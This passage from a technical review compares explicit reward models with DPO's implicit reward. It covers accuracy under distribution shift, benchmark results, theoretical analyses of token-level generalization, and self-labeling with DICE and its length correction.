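| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit reward models are less robust than explicit ones to token-level shifts, but do as well or better under domain shifts. They attribute this to the implicit reward's greater reliance on the particular tokens in a response. The results for each test set support part of their conclusion.

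| Test set | Trained on UltraFeedback, explicit | Trained on UltraFeedback, implicit | Trained on RewardMATH, explicit | Trained on RewardMATH, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
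| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward was 10.6 points less accurate than the explicit one on the original responses, and it was also less accurate on paraphrases and translations. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both by 6 to 7 points, while translation lowered the explicit reward's accuracy by about 10 points and the implicit reward's by about 3. These results show that the implicit reward was less accurate on everything close to its training data, but not that changes in wording reduced its accuracy more than the explicit reward's.

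The models trained on RewardMATH provide the stronger evidence on wording. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked about 97% of the RewardMATH test pairs correctly. On the mathematics pairs from *RewardBench*, the explicit models ranked 99% correctly, while the accuracy of the implicit rewards fell to chance.

I'd be careful about reading even this as a difference in mathematical judgment, though.

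Models this small seem unlikely to have reached 99% accuracy by checking the solutions after only 1,000 training pairs. They may have learned a feature of style that separates correct from incorrect solutions in both datasets. The implicit reward was also far more accurate on these pairs after training on chat (73.7%) than after training on mathematics (51.5%), which is hard to explain if the score measures mathematical skill.

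The advantage under domain shift is also uneven. After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward led by 22 points on the mathematics pairs from *RewardBench* and by 8 on code, but the two kinds of reward tied on RewardMATH. After training on RewardMATH, neither kind ranked chat responses better than chance. Code was the only domain where the implicit reward led after training on either dataset.

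Razin and colleagues repeated the experiments with another kind of explicit reward model, which is asked whether a response to a prompt is good and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. After training on UltraFeedback, its accuracy was 71.4% on UltraFeedback, 66.6% under token-level shift and 61.6% under domain shift. These results were close to those for models with a linear layer.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

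The studies disagree most clearly about familiar data. Lin and colleagues found no overall difference between explicit reward models and implicit rewards, while Razin and colleagues found that explicit models were 10.6 points more accurate on UltraFeedback. Part of this disagreement comes from the choice of dataset. On UltraFeedback alone, Lin and colleagues' explicit models were also slightly ahead, averaging 80.5% compared with 78.8% for the implicit rewards.

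The amount of training data probably accounts for much of the rest. Lin and colleagues trained on about 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs for one or two passes, and Razin and colleagues on 2,000 pairs for five. Accuracy in the smaller runs was about 5 points lower for explicit reward models and 14 points lower for implicit rewards. The language models also differed, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of data. But they fit the token-level explanation, because a small training set contains fewer of the wordings in the test set. If the amount of data is the reason, the problem must mostly disappear by about 20,000 pairs, because when Lin and colleagues trained on 22,000 Arena pairs, the implicit reward did at least as well as the explicit one on average.

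Training repeatedly on a small dataset can also lead to memorization. Razin and colleagues' models ended up ranking more than 99% of their training pairs correctly. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes an experiment with random preference labels, which contain no pattern to learn. DPO's training loss fell close to zero at every β tested, while its loss on correctly labeled validation pairs rose. The explicit reward model's loss stayed near that of random guessing. This suggests that the implicit reward can memorize labels more easily, which would hurt it most when data are scarce.

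The difference in β is a less likely explanation. Lin and colleagues used 0.03 and Razin and colleagues used 0.01, but the latter found the same pattern with lower and higher values in tests on Llama-3.1-8B. In the sweep by Lin and colleagues, changing β from 0.03 to 0.1 changed accuracy by at most about a point.

The two papers disagree about shifts partly because they define them differently. Lin and colleagues classify a shift by whether the prompts or the responses come from a new source, while Razin and colleagues classify it by whether the wording or the task changes. Using a new language model to answer familiar prompts is a response shift, but it changes both the wording and the content of the responses. Moving from Reddit posts to news articles is a prompt shift, but the task is still summarization. Most of the unfamiliar data in Lin and colleagues' comparison therefore stayed within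 chat, question answering and summarization, where both comparisons mostly favor explicit models.

The evidence conflicts most on mathematics and code. Lin and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and found the explicit model ahead on the reasoning section of *RewardBench*, with 83% against 72% for the implicit reward. Razin and colleagues found the implicit reward ahead on both the mathematics and the code pairs from that section, averaging 78% against 63% for the explicit models. The explicit model's score differs more between the two studies than the implicit reward's, so the explicit model may need more preference data before it transfers to reasoning. Training one set of models on 2,000, 20,000 and 100,000 preference pairs would test this.

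### What public benchmarks found

Public benchmarks mostly test released models, which differ in size, training data and tuning. Their scores are therefore better evidence of how good the available DPO models are than of whether the implicit reward is a good kind of reward.

Lambert and colleagues noted in *RewardBench* (2024) that nobody had studied how DPO models compare with reward models trained as classifiers. DPO models did well on the benchmark, except on the Prior Sets section, which reuses test sets from older preference datasets. The other sections use pairs that the researchers selected or built to have a clear answer. The benchmark's chosen responses are about as long as the rejected ones or shorter, so a preference for long answers doesn't help.

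In *RM-Bench*, Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models and found that DPO models outperformed classifiers trained on the same preference data. This seems to contradict the results of Lin and colleagues, but the test pairs are unusual. In the chat section, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and a version with factual errors, so the two responses often differ by only a few words. Mathematics and code, where Razin and colleagues found an advantage for implicit rewards, make up half of the average score.

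*RM-Bench* also shows how much accuracy depends on the choice of pairs. Its "hard" accuracy counts only pairs in which the incorrect response is more detailed or has more formatting than the correct one. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an explicit reward model, averaged 70.1% over all pairs, but the best models scored only 46.6% on the hard ones, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Two benchmarks from 2026 still include implicit rewards, though the DPO models they test date from 2023 and 2024. *RMGAP* tests whether a reward model can adapt to what a user asks for. Each item has four responses in different styles and a prompt that suits only one of them. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community workshop. *RMGAP* evaluates an explicit reward model and a DPO model from the Tulu 3 family, both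 built on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Domain | Pairs, explicit | Pairs, DPO | Best of four, explicit | Best of four, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 65.1% | 56.4% | 42.7% | 32.4% |
| Writing | 62.4% | 56.0% | 38.3% | 31.2% |
| Reasoning | 59.2% | 54.1% | 34.8% | 29.4% |
| Safety | 63.9% | 55.0% | 41.3% | 31.3% |
| Average | 62.7% | 55.4% | 39.3% | 31.1% |

The explicit model scored higher in every domain, by the smallest margin in reasoning. The two models share a base model but may differ in their training pairs and in how carefully they were tuned, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. Both models also scored poorly, given that random guessing would get 50% on pairs and 25% on the best of four.

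*Reward Auditor* reports a more favorable result for one DPO model. Zang and colleagues changed prompts and responses from *RM-Bench* in ten ways and measured how much each change lowered 26 reward models' confidence in the better response. On chat, 20 models were significantly less confident when synonyms replaced key words, and 22 were when the responses were in another language. Tulu-2-DPO-13B was one of four models with no significant loss from any of the ten changes.

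This looks like the opposite of what Razin and colleagues found, but one model is too little evidence to be sure. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, apparently another DPO model, had the two largest losses in the audit, both when the responses became longer or more heavily formatted. The measure also favors weak models in one respect, because if a reward model gives every pair a probability near 50%, its confidence can't fall much.

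### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy ignores the size of the margin between the two rewards. Suppose a reward model ranks 70% of pairs correctly by a margin of 0.1 and the other 30% incorrectly by a margin of 1. Its accuracy is 70%, but its average margin is −0.23, so training a policy on it could make the policy worse.

Razin and colleagues also measured the average absolute margin, divided by the standard deviation of each model's rewards. The explicit models had larger margins than the implicit ones in all six combinations of training and test data. On familiar UltraFeedback pairs, the average was 1.01 for explicit models and 0.81 for implicit ones. Earlier work by Razin and others proved that reinforcement learning is slow when a reward model gives a policy's responses nearly equal rewards, so wider margins can speed up training.

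A wider margin helps only when the better response gets the higher reward, but this measure also counts margins on pairs ranked incorrectly. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit models had slightly larger margins than the implicit rewards on the mathematics pairs from *RewardBench* (1.09 against 1.06), but they ranked only 51% of those pairs correctly, while the implicit rewards ranked 74% correctly.

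Accuracy on pairs is also an imperfect guide to how well a model picks the best of several responses, because the best response must win every comparison with the alternatives. In *RMGAP*, two ways of using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a judge differed by 3.1 points on pairs (61.3% and 58.2%), but by only 0.4 points when picking the best of four (37.2% and 36.8%).

Accuracy on one set of pairs is also a poor measure of how stable a reward is when the text changes. Zang and colleagues trained two policies with PPO on each of ten reward models, one with ordinary data and one with altered prompts and responses, and had GPT-5 compare the two. The more confidence a reward model had lost in the audit, the worse its policy did after training on altered data, with a rank correlation of −0.88. However, they had picked five reward models that lost little confidence and five that lost a lot, which tends to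 exaggerate a correlation, and ten models is a small sample.

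## Why the two kinds of reward model generalize differently

Even when an explicit reward model and an implicit one differ only in how they turn the network's output into a score, the explicit model is usually better at ranking responses with unfamiliar wording, while the implicit one sometimes does better on mathematics and code.

Researchers have proposed two main explanations for the weakness of implicit rewards. One is that the network behind an implicit reward has a harder task, because it must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. The other is that an implicit reward depends too heavily on the exact tokens in its training data.

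### Recognizing good responses and writing them

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Computer scientists call this difference a generation-verification gap. If P ≠ NP, as most of them believe, there are problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly but can't find quickly.

An explicit reward model only has to judge responses, whereas raising a response's score under an implicit reward means making the network more likely to write it. If writing good responses is harder to learn than recognizing them, an implicit reward should need more data or a larger network to reach the same accuracy.

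Razin and colleagues found hints of this idea in two 2024 papers, *RLHF Workflow* by Dong and colleagues and *D2PO* by Singhal and colleagues. *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 ICML workshop paper, argues for it directly. It reports that writing good answers is generally harder than telling good answers from bad ones, and that a model needs more capacity to fit the DPO objective.

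Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) developed the idea in more detail in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They set out to explain why methods that train an explicit reward model and then score new responses with it usually do better than DPO in practice. This is puzzling because a reward model learns about preferences only from the labeled pairs, so passing the data through it can lose information but can't add any. They also prove that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy if reward models and policies can express the same set of rewards, the network can represent the best policy, and every optimization succeeds.

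Swamy and colleagues experimented with Pythia models that summarize Reddit posts, and used the DPO loss throughout to rule out differences between training algorithms. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, an explicit reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new preference pair. As judged by GPT-4o, one round of this improved even a policy that had already finished DPO training. The reward model was trained on the same human labels as that policy, so it must have learned something from them that the policy had not.

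In a comparison of three scorers with the same starting model and training pairs, the explicit reward model predicted held-out preferences best. The log-probability of a policy trained without a reference model came second, and DPO's implicit reward came last. The order was the same when each scorer picked the best of many summaries.

Swamy and colleagues explain this by supposing that the reward for a good summary is a fairly simple function. Neural networks, even large ones, tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples. The best policy for a simple reward can be much more complicated, because choosing each token well depends on how the whole response will turn out. RLHF learns the simple function first and then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches among all policies.

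As evidence that summaries are easy to judge, they report that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one of the same size, and that a much larger one did no better. This fits their explanation, although noisy labels could also have kept the larger model from improving.

### Ranking responses that the model can't write

Razin and colleagues reply that an implicit reward can recognize correct responses even if its network can't write them. Suppose that each prompt $x$ has a set $\mathcal{C}(x)$ of correct responses. They call a reward a verifier with margin δ if every correct response scores at least δ higher than every incorrect one. They prove that an implicit reward can be such a verifier even when its policy satisfies

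$$\pi(\mathcal{C}(x) \mid x) \le \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\mathcal{C}(x) \mid x)\; e^{\delta/\beta}$$

where $\pi(\mathcal{C}(x) \mid x)$ is the total probability that the policy writes a correct response.

The proof uses the optimal policy for a reward of δ for every correct response and 0 for every incorrect one. This policy's implicit rewards for correct and incorrect responses differ by exactly δ. Its partition function is greater than 1, so the probability of a correct response grows by less than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

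With β = 0.1 and δ = 1, this factor is about 22,000. If the reference model writes a correct response once in a billion attempts, this policy writes one about once in 45,000 attempts. The policy ranks every correct response above every incorrect one, but it is still nearly useless for finding a correct answer.

The same reasoning gives a lower limit on how often the policy writes a correct response. In a verifier with margin δ, every correct response has a log ratio at least δ/β higher than every incorrect one, so the policy's odds of writing a correct response are at least $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times the reference model's. If the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time, a verifier's policy with β = 0.1 and δ = 1 would solve it more than 99.9% of the time. The policy can therefore recognize correct responses but often fail to write them only when the reference model almost never solves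 the problem or when the margin is small compared with β.

This definition of a verifier is strict. A verifier's policy has to improve on every problem, but the Llama model that Yuan and colleagues trained with DPO became much worse at solving mathematics problems. Its implicit reward was therefore not a verifier by this definition, even though it was good at choosing among other models' solutions. It ranked many solutions well without ranking every possible correct solution above every possible wrong one.

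The theorem establishes only that a suitable policy exists, not whether training will find it or how many labels that would take, so Razin and colleagues also ran an experiment.

Razin and colleagues chose a task whose solutions are easier to check than to find. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a graph that visits every vertex once and returns to the start. No one knows a fast method for finding such cycles in large graphs, but checking one only requires confirming that each step follows an edge. Each prompt described a graph with ten vertices and at least one Hamiltonian cycle. The chosen response listed the vertices in an order that formed a Hamiltonian cycle, and the rejected response listed them in an order that did not. They trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 such pairs and tested it on 200.

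| | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on test pairs | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct cycles written | – | None |

The policy behind the implicit reward made one attempt at each graph in the training and test sets and never wrote a correct cycle. Other β values, learning rates and graph sizes gave similar results. The difference in test accuracy amounts to two or three pairs, so the two kinds of reward did about equally well.

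The ranking task may have been easier than it sounds. If the rejected orders were random, about six of their ten steps would use edges that don't exist, and a model could rank most pairs correctly by checking only a few steps. It is also unsurprising that the policy wrote no correct cycles. In a graph with a single cycle, a random order of ten vertices is correct about once in 181,000 attempts, so a policy could become many times better than random and still not write a correct cycle for any of 1,200 graphs.

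Even so, the experiment is a clear counterexample to the claim that an implicit reward must learn to generate before it can verify. An implicit reward could still need more labels than an explicit one in other settings. Razin and colleagues mention a construction by Shi and colleagues (2025) where this happens, but they object that it uses unusual reward models and an estimation method tailored to one particular reward.

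Razin and colleagues still accept that generation-verification gaps may help explain why models trained with DPO often write worse responses than models trained with RLHF. But they reject the same gap as an explanation for why implicit rewards rank held-out pairs less accurately. The Hamiltonian experiment is an extreme case of the gap, since the implicit reward ranks cycles almost perfectly while its policy can't write one.

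### What one training step changes

Razin and colleagues base their own explanation on how a single training step changes the reward of a response that is not in the training data. The training pair has prompt $x$, chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, and the unseen response $y'$ answers some prompt $x'$. To keep the formulas readable, they assume that training adjusts only the network's last layer, so the hidden representations, which are the internal vectors that feed into this layer, stay fixed.

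For an explicit reward model, the change is

$$\Delta r(x',y') = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h_{x',y'},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l} \big\rangle$$

Here $h_{x,y}$ is the hidden representation after the network has processed the prompt and the whole response. The brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors point in similar directions. The learning rate is η, and $g = \sigma(r(x,y_l) - r(x,y_w))$ is the weight of the training pair, which is larger when the model ranks the two responses in the wrong order.

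So the new response gains reward if its representation is more similar to the chosen response's than to the rejected one's. Its words affect the change in its reward only through the representation. Since hidden representations capture a good deal of meaning, a paraphrase of the chosen response should gain reward even if the two share no words.

The formula for an implicit reward is longer, because the reward is a sum over tokens and each token has its own probability:

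$$\Delta \hat r(x',y') \approx \eta\, g\, \beta^2 \Big[ \sum_{k,m} \rho_{k,m}(y_w)\, \big\langle h_{x',y'_{<k}}, h_{x,y_{w,<m}} \big\rangle - \sum_{k,m} \rho_{k,m}(y_l)\, \big\langle h_{x',y'_{<k}}, h_{x,y_{l,<m}} \big\rangle \Big]$$

The index $k$ runs over positions in the new response, and $m$ over positions in the training response. The vector $h_{x,y_{<m}}$ is the hidden representation just before token $m$, and $g$ is the same weight as before, computed from the implicit rewards. The approximation leaves out terms of order η², which are small because the learning rate η is small.

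The inner products again measure similarity, but each one now has a coefficient ρ that depends on the tokens themselves. For a training response $v$, which is either $y_w$ or $y_l$, the coefficient is

$$\rho_{k,m}(v) = \mathbb{1}[y'_k = v_m] - \pi_\theta(y'_k \mid x, v_{<m}) - \pi_\theta(v_m \mid x', y'_{<k}) + \sum_{u} \pi_\theta(u \mid x', y'_{<k})\, \pi_\theta(u \mid x, v_{<m})$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. The next two terms subtract each token's probability at the other token's position. The last term, a sum over every token $u$ in the vocabulary, measures how similar the two next-token distributions are.

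If the tokens match, ρ is positive, so similarity to the chosen response raises the reward, as it does in an explicit reward model. If they differ, ρ can be negative, and similarity then lowers the reward. A negative ρ is most likely when each token would fit well in the other's place, as with synonyms.

A small example shows why. Suppose the vocabulary has four words, the chosen response is "yes" and the rejected one is "no". The model currently gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and the other three words 0.2 each. The table shows the coefficients for each possible response to the same prompt.

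| Response | Probability | ρ with chosen "yes" | ρ with rejected "no" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.4 | 0.48 | −0.32 | 0.80 |
| sure | 0.2 | −0.32 | −0.12 | −0.20 |
| no | 0.2 | −0.32 | 0.88 | −1.20 |
| never | 0.2 | −0.32 | −0.12 | −0.20 |

The last column gives the direction and relative size of each change in reward. "Sure" means the same as "yes" here, but its reward falls. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so raising "yes" takes probability from the alternatives, including its synonyms. An explicit reward model has no such constraint and can raise the scores of "yes" and "sure" together.

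"Sure" and "never" also fall by the same amount, so this training step does nothing to rank one above the other.

### Unseen tokens and unseen prompts

Razin and colleagues turn this last observation into a theorem. It covers training with a small enough learning rate and makes these assumptions:

- Hidden representations stay fixed.
- Every response in the training data is a single token.
- Both kinds of reward model are able to rank all the training pairs correctly.
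- The reference model is the model from which training starts.
- The test responses are single tokens that never appear as responses in the training data.

Both kinds of reward model then learn to rank the training pairs perfectly. On the test pairs, the implicit reward's accuracy is exactly 0.5 throughout training, however well the hidden representations capture meaning. This is because the last layer has a separate set of weights for each token, and DPO training doesn't change the weights of unseen tokens. The rewards of two unseen tokens can still change as other tokens gain or lose probability, but they change by the same amount, so every test pair remains tied.

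The explicit model does better if the representations are well organized. Among all directions that separate chosen from rejected representations in the training data, one has the widest margin. After enough training, the explicit model correctly ranks every test pair that this direction ranks correctly.

Taken literally, the theorem describes an unrealistic situation, because real responses have many tokens and almost any common word appears somewhere in a large preference dataset. Training also changes the hidden representations, which gives an implicit reward another way to generalize. Razin and colleagues note that when these representations change, their formula for one training step gains extra terms that depend on the network's architecture and are harder to interpret. They trained every weight in their experiments.

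Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, reach a more encouraging conclusion from nearly the same equations. They also start with fixed representations and single-token responses, but they consider new prompts with familiar responses. In their analysis, the effect of a training pair on a new pair's reward margin depends on the similarity of the two prompts, multiplied by a factor that compares the tokens. The factor is 2 if both pairs have the same chosen token and the same rejected token, −2 if the roles are reversed, and 0 if all four tokens differ, so unseen tokens remain tied.

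Im and Li then prove a guarantee for prompts that fall into pairs of clusters. One cluster might contain statements that fit a personality trait and its partner statements that don't. Each cluster has a fixed chosen response and a fixed rejected response, and different traits correspond to perpendicular directions among the hidden representations. If the clusters are tight enough and don't share too many response tokens, a limited amount of training is very likely to rank all the training pairs correctly. With $K$ pairs of clusters and $Q$ training examples per cluster, the share of new prompts on which the implicit reward gets the order wrong is then at most

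$$2KQ^2 e^{-Q^{1/4}/6}$$

This bound falls below 100% only when $Q$ exceeds five billion, so its numerical value is of little use. Im and Li also derive a tighter version. The conditions are more informative, because they imply that the guarantee is harder to obtain when there are more traits or when different traits use the same response tokens.

To test the analysis on a real model, Im and Li trained all the weights of a LLaMA-2 model on Persona, an Anthropic dataset of statements that do or don't fit various traits. The model had to say whether each statement was something it would say. Reward margins grew on both training and unseen statements, and grew faster when the data covered fewer traits. The answers were always "Yes" or "No", so the experiment tested generalization to new prompts but not to newly worded responses.

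### Paraphrased answers to the same questions

Razin and colleagues used the same dataset to test new wording. Their prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the chosen response always expressed agreement. They wrote four agreements, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four disagreements, such as "Considering the statement, I say no". They trained four small models on 80 prompts, then tested them on those prompts and 40 new ones, with both the original responses and paraphrases. The paraphrases included "My response would be certainly" for agreement and "I lean toward not really" for disagreement.

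| Responses | Prompts | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training | 100% | 100% |
| Original | New | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | New | 100% | 1.9% |

The second row agrees with Im and Li's result, since new prompts did not hurt accuracy as long as the responses were familiar. With paraphrases, the implicit reward scored the disagreement higher nearly every time, while the explicit model made no mistakes. Changing β or the learning rate made little difference.

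The hidden representations contained the information needed to rank the paraphrases even before reward training. Razin and colleagues computed the widest-margin direction from the original responses and applied it to the paraphrases. It ranked every pair correctly in the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of pairs in the base models.

An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing, so the implicit reward had learned something that made it favor the wrong responses. Razin and colleagues attribute this to negative coefficients like those for "sure" in the example. A shared first word may be another, simpler cause. Two of the four original disagreements start with "My judgement", and both paraphrased agreements start with "My response". Training lowers the probability of starting with "My", which lowers the reward of the paraphrased agreements too. The implicit reward would still be relying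 on a superficial token cue, but paraphrases that didn't share this word might have given an accuracy closer to 50%.

The effect is also far larger than any seen in ordinary text. On UltraFeedback, paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both kinds of reward about equally. A model can fit a dataset of only eight short responses by learning little more than which words to favor, whereas thousands of long responses share many words with any paraphrase.

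Saying "yes" is very easy, so the Persona experiment had almost no generation-verification gap, yet the implicit reward failed on the paraphrases. The Hamiltonian task has a large gap, and the implicit reward did as well as the explicit model there, on test responses made up of the same ten vertex numbers as the training responses. We would expect both results if accuracy depends on familiar tokens, and the opposite results if it depends on how hard the responses are to write.

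However, both tasks are artificial. Either explanation could account for the implicit reward's lower accuracy on Swamy and colleagues' summaries, because held-out summaries contain new wording and good summaries may also be harder to write than to judge. If reliance on tokens is the cause, it would also affect what a DPO model writes. Razin and colleagues suggest in a talk on their work that this helps explain why reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model often beats DPO.

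### Intermediate tokens, the reference model and the softmax

Two other differences between the formulas could affect generalization. An explicit reward model uses the hidden representation at the end of the response, when the network has processed all of it. An implicit reward also uses the representations before each token, which may be misleading because they cover only part of the response. And it subtracts the reference model's log-probability, which has no counterpart in an explicit model.

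Razin and colleagues tested both possibilities by training two variants of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. One was an explicit reward model that averaged the hidden representations at all positions in the response. The other was an implicit reward model trained without a reference model, so its score was the policy's log-probability. Both variants behaved much like the standard versions, and the explicit models remained more accurate when the wording changed. Razin and colleagues add that intermediate representations might still do harm in tasks where the last token can reverse the meaning of a response.

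In Swamy and colleagues' summarization experiments, the reference model did matter somewhat, since the policy trained without one predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did. The two findings are compatible. The reference term may add to the difference in accuracy on some data, but removing it doesn't close the gap. (Dropping the reference model from the score of a finished DPO model is a different change.)

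*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* traces the problem to the way in which DPO adjusts token probabilities. A language model's last layer gives each token $v$ in the vocabulary a raw score $z_v$, called a logit. The log-softmax function turns logits into log-probabilities:

$$\log \pi(v) = z_v - \log \sum_{u} e^{z_u}$$

The paper argues that learning through these probabilities is inefficient because vocabularies are large and most tokens are rare. It proposes removing the log-softmax and computing the reward from the logits. It reports that this makes the implicit reward model more effective and suggests that it could help methods such as PRIME.

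Razin and colleagues' analysis suggests that without the log-softmax, raising the logit of "yes" would no longer lower the reward for "sure". The last three terms of ρ would disappear, leaving 1 for matching tokens and 0 for all others. With fixed hidden representations, a paraphrase would no longer lose reward for being similar to a chosen response, but it would gain reward only if the two shared tokens. Two unseen single-token responses would still get equal rewards.

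A drawback of basing the reward on logits is that adding the same number to every logit at some position changes the reward but not the model's probabilities. Such a reward is no longer a log ratio of two policies, and the proof that each set of equivalent rewards contains exactly one log-ratio reward doesn't apply to it. This matters less in PRIME, where the reward model only scores text and a separate policy writes it.

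### The advantage under domain shift

None of this explains why implicit rewards sometimes do better than explicit models on a new kind of task. If mathematics problems have little in common with the chat data used in training, similarity to the training responses is little help in identifying the right solution. That would remove the explicit model's advantage, but it would only make the two kinds of model about equal. Yet after training on chat, the implicit reward was well ahead on both the mathematics and the code pairs from *RewardBench*.

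The tests with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also make two possible causes less likely. The implicit reward still did as well as the explicit model or better under domain shift without its reference model, and averaging over all positions didn't give the explicit model the same ability. Razin and colleagues write that other factors probably affect generalization, and they leave open whether implicit rewards are consistently better on some tasks.

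Sensitivity to individual tokens could help with code, because a correct program and a faulty one may differ by a single symbol. The reward margins fit this idea. After training on chat, the average margin between the two programs in a pair was 0.41 standard deviations for explicit models and 0.32 for implicit rewards, which suggests that the programs are usually very similar. On the mathematics pairs from the same benchmark, both margins were more than 1, so small differences between responses seem unlikely to explain the implicit reward's lead in mathematics.

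## What happens when the implicit reward is used to train or steer models

Optimization is a harder test of the implicit reward than ranking pairs of responses chosen in advance, because it searches for high-reward responses and so tends to find ones that the reward overrates. Optimizing a model for the implicit reward should improve the model if the reward captures preferences, but any flaws in the reward should do more harm as the optimization gets stronger.

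### Self-labeling with iterative DPO

Iterative DPO repeats DPO on new responses from the model in training. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt.
2. A scorer rates the responses.
3. The highest-scoring response to each prompt becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one.
4. DPO trains the policy on these pairs, with the policy from the start of the round as the new reference model.

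The scorer is often an explicit reward model or a language model given grading instructions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, instead used the policy's own implicit reward, so their method (DICE) needs no new labels. In each round, the reward is the log ratio between the current policy and the previous round's reference model.

A model can improve by grading its own responses, even though its implicit reward contains no new information about what people prefer. One explanation is that sampling from the policy adds responses that the original dataset lacked, including bad ones that the policy generates often. Ordinary DPO never directly lowers the probability of a bad response that isn't in its dataset.

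Another explanation follows from the formula for the optimal policy. Call the DPO-trained policy $\pi_0$, and suppose we could maximize its implicit reward exactly, with the same β. If the KL penalty still refers to the original reference model, $\pi_0$ is already optimal and nothing changes. But if $\pi_0$ becomes the new reference model, the optimal policy is

$$\pi_1(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

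Relative to the original reference model, the log ratio has doubled, apart from a constant for each prompt. Self-labeling therefore pushes the policy further in the direction of its first DPO training. (DICE keeps only the best and worst responses and not their scores, so it won't follow this formula exactly.)

Chen and colleagues started from two models that other developers had trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. They sampled 16 responses from the policy for each prompt. They also mixed some of the original preference pairs into the training data to keep the policy from forgetting what it had learned from those pairs. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which adjust for the GPT-4 judge's bias toward long answers.

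| Training after the first DPO run | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 18.2% |
| DICE, one round | 19.0% | 25.1% |
| DICE, two rounds | 20.7% | 27.6% |
| DICE, three rounds | 14.0% | 20.6% |
| Two rounds, with the model prompted to grade its responses | 14.1% | 21.8% |
| Two more rounds of DPO on the original pairs | 5.0% | 21.0% |

Two rounds of DICE clearly beat the alternatives. Chen and colleagues chose some of their settings by AlpacaEval score, so Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, is a better test. On Arena-Hard, two rounds raised Zephyr's score from 10.2% to 18.5% and Llama's from 22.3% to 39.1%.

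The third round undid most of the gain. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed. Another possible cause, based on the argument about doubling, is that each round also amplifies the implicit reward's errors.

They also tried PPO with Zephyr's implicit reward as the score. The length-controlled win rate rose only from 12.7% to 13.3%, and the ordinary win rate fell from 10.7% to 8.6%, though they did little tuning.

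### DICE's length correction

Most of DICE's success depends on correcting the reward for response length. Without this correction, the responses that Zephyr's implicit reward ranked highest were on average 1,031 characters longer than the ones it ranked lowest. In the original UltraFeedback pairs, chosen and rejected responses have about the same length.

This may be partly because the policy generated these responses itself. At each token, the average log ratio over the policy's own choices is a KL divergence, which is never negative. If the policy differs a little from its reference model at every token, the implicit reward therefore tends to grow with the length of the response. Suppose the divergence averages 0.05 per token and β = 0.1. A 100-token response then gets a reward of about 0.5 and a 400-token response about 2, whatever their quality. An optimal policy for a reward that ignores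 length wouldn't show this tendency, because its token contributions add up to the true reward minus a constant. The tendency therefore suggests that the learned reward is imperfect.

DICE subtracts a penalty for each character:

$$r_{\mathrm{LR}}(x,y) = \hat r_\theta(x,y) - \alpha\,|y|$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the response. Chen and colleagues search for the α that makes the chosen and rejected responses equally long on average. For Zephyr, α was 0.023, which reduced the average length difference from 1,031 characters to −21.

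The next table shows what one round did to Zephyr when it trained only on self-labeled pairs.

| Length penalty | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 15.4% | 2,570 |
| α = 0.023 | 18.9% | 19.3% | 2,109 |
| α = 0.046 | 14.4% | 9.1% | 876 |

Without a length penalty, the length-controlled win rate rose by less than a percentage point from 12.7%. Training on the raw implicit reward mostly made the model write more. The reward still carried a useful signal about quality once the penalty removed the effect of length.

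### Implicit and explicit labels compared

Chen and colleagues tested whether an explicit reward model would label the responses better by training one from Zephyr's reference model on the same 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. On 500 pairs of Zephyr's responses, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for the explicit model. A second explicit model, which others had trained on 555,000 pairs, agreed 65.6% of the time.

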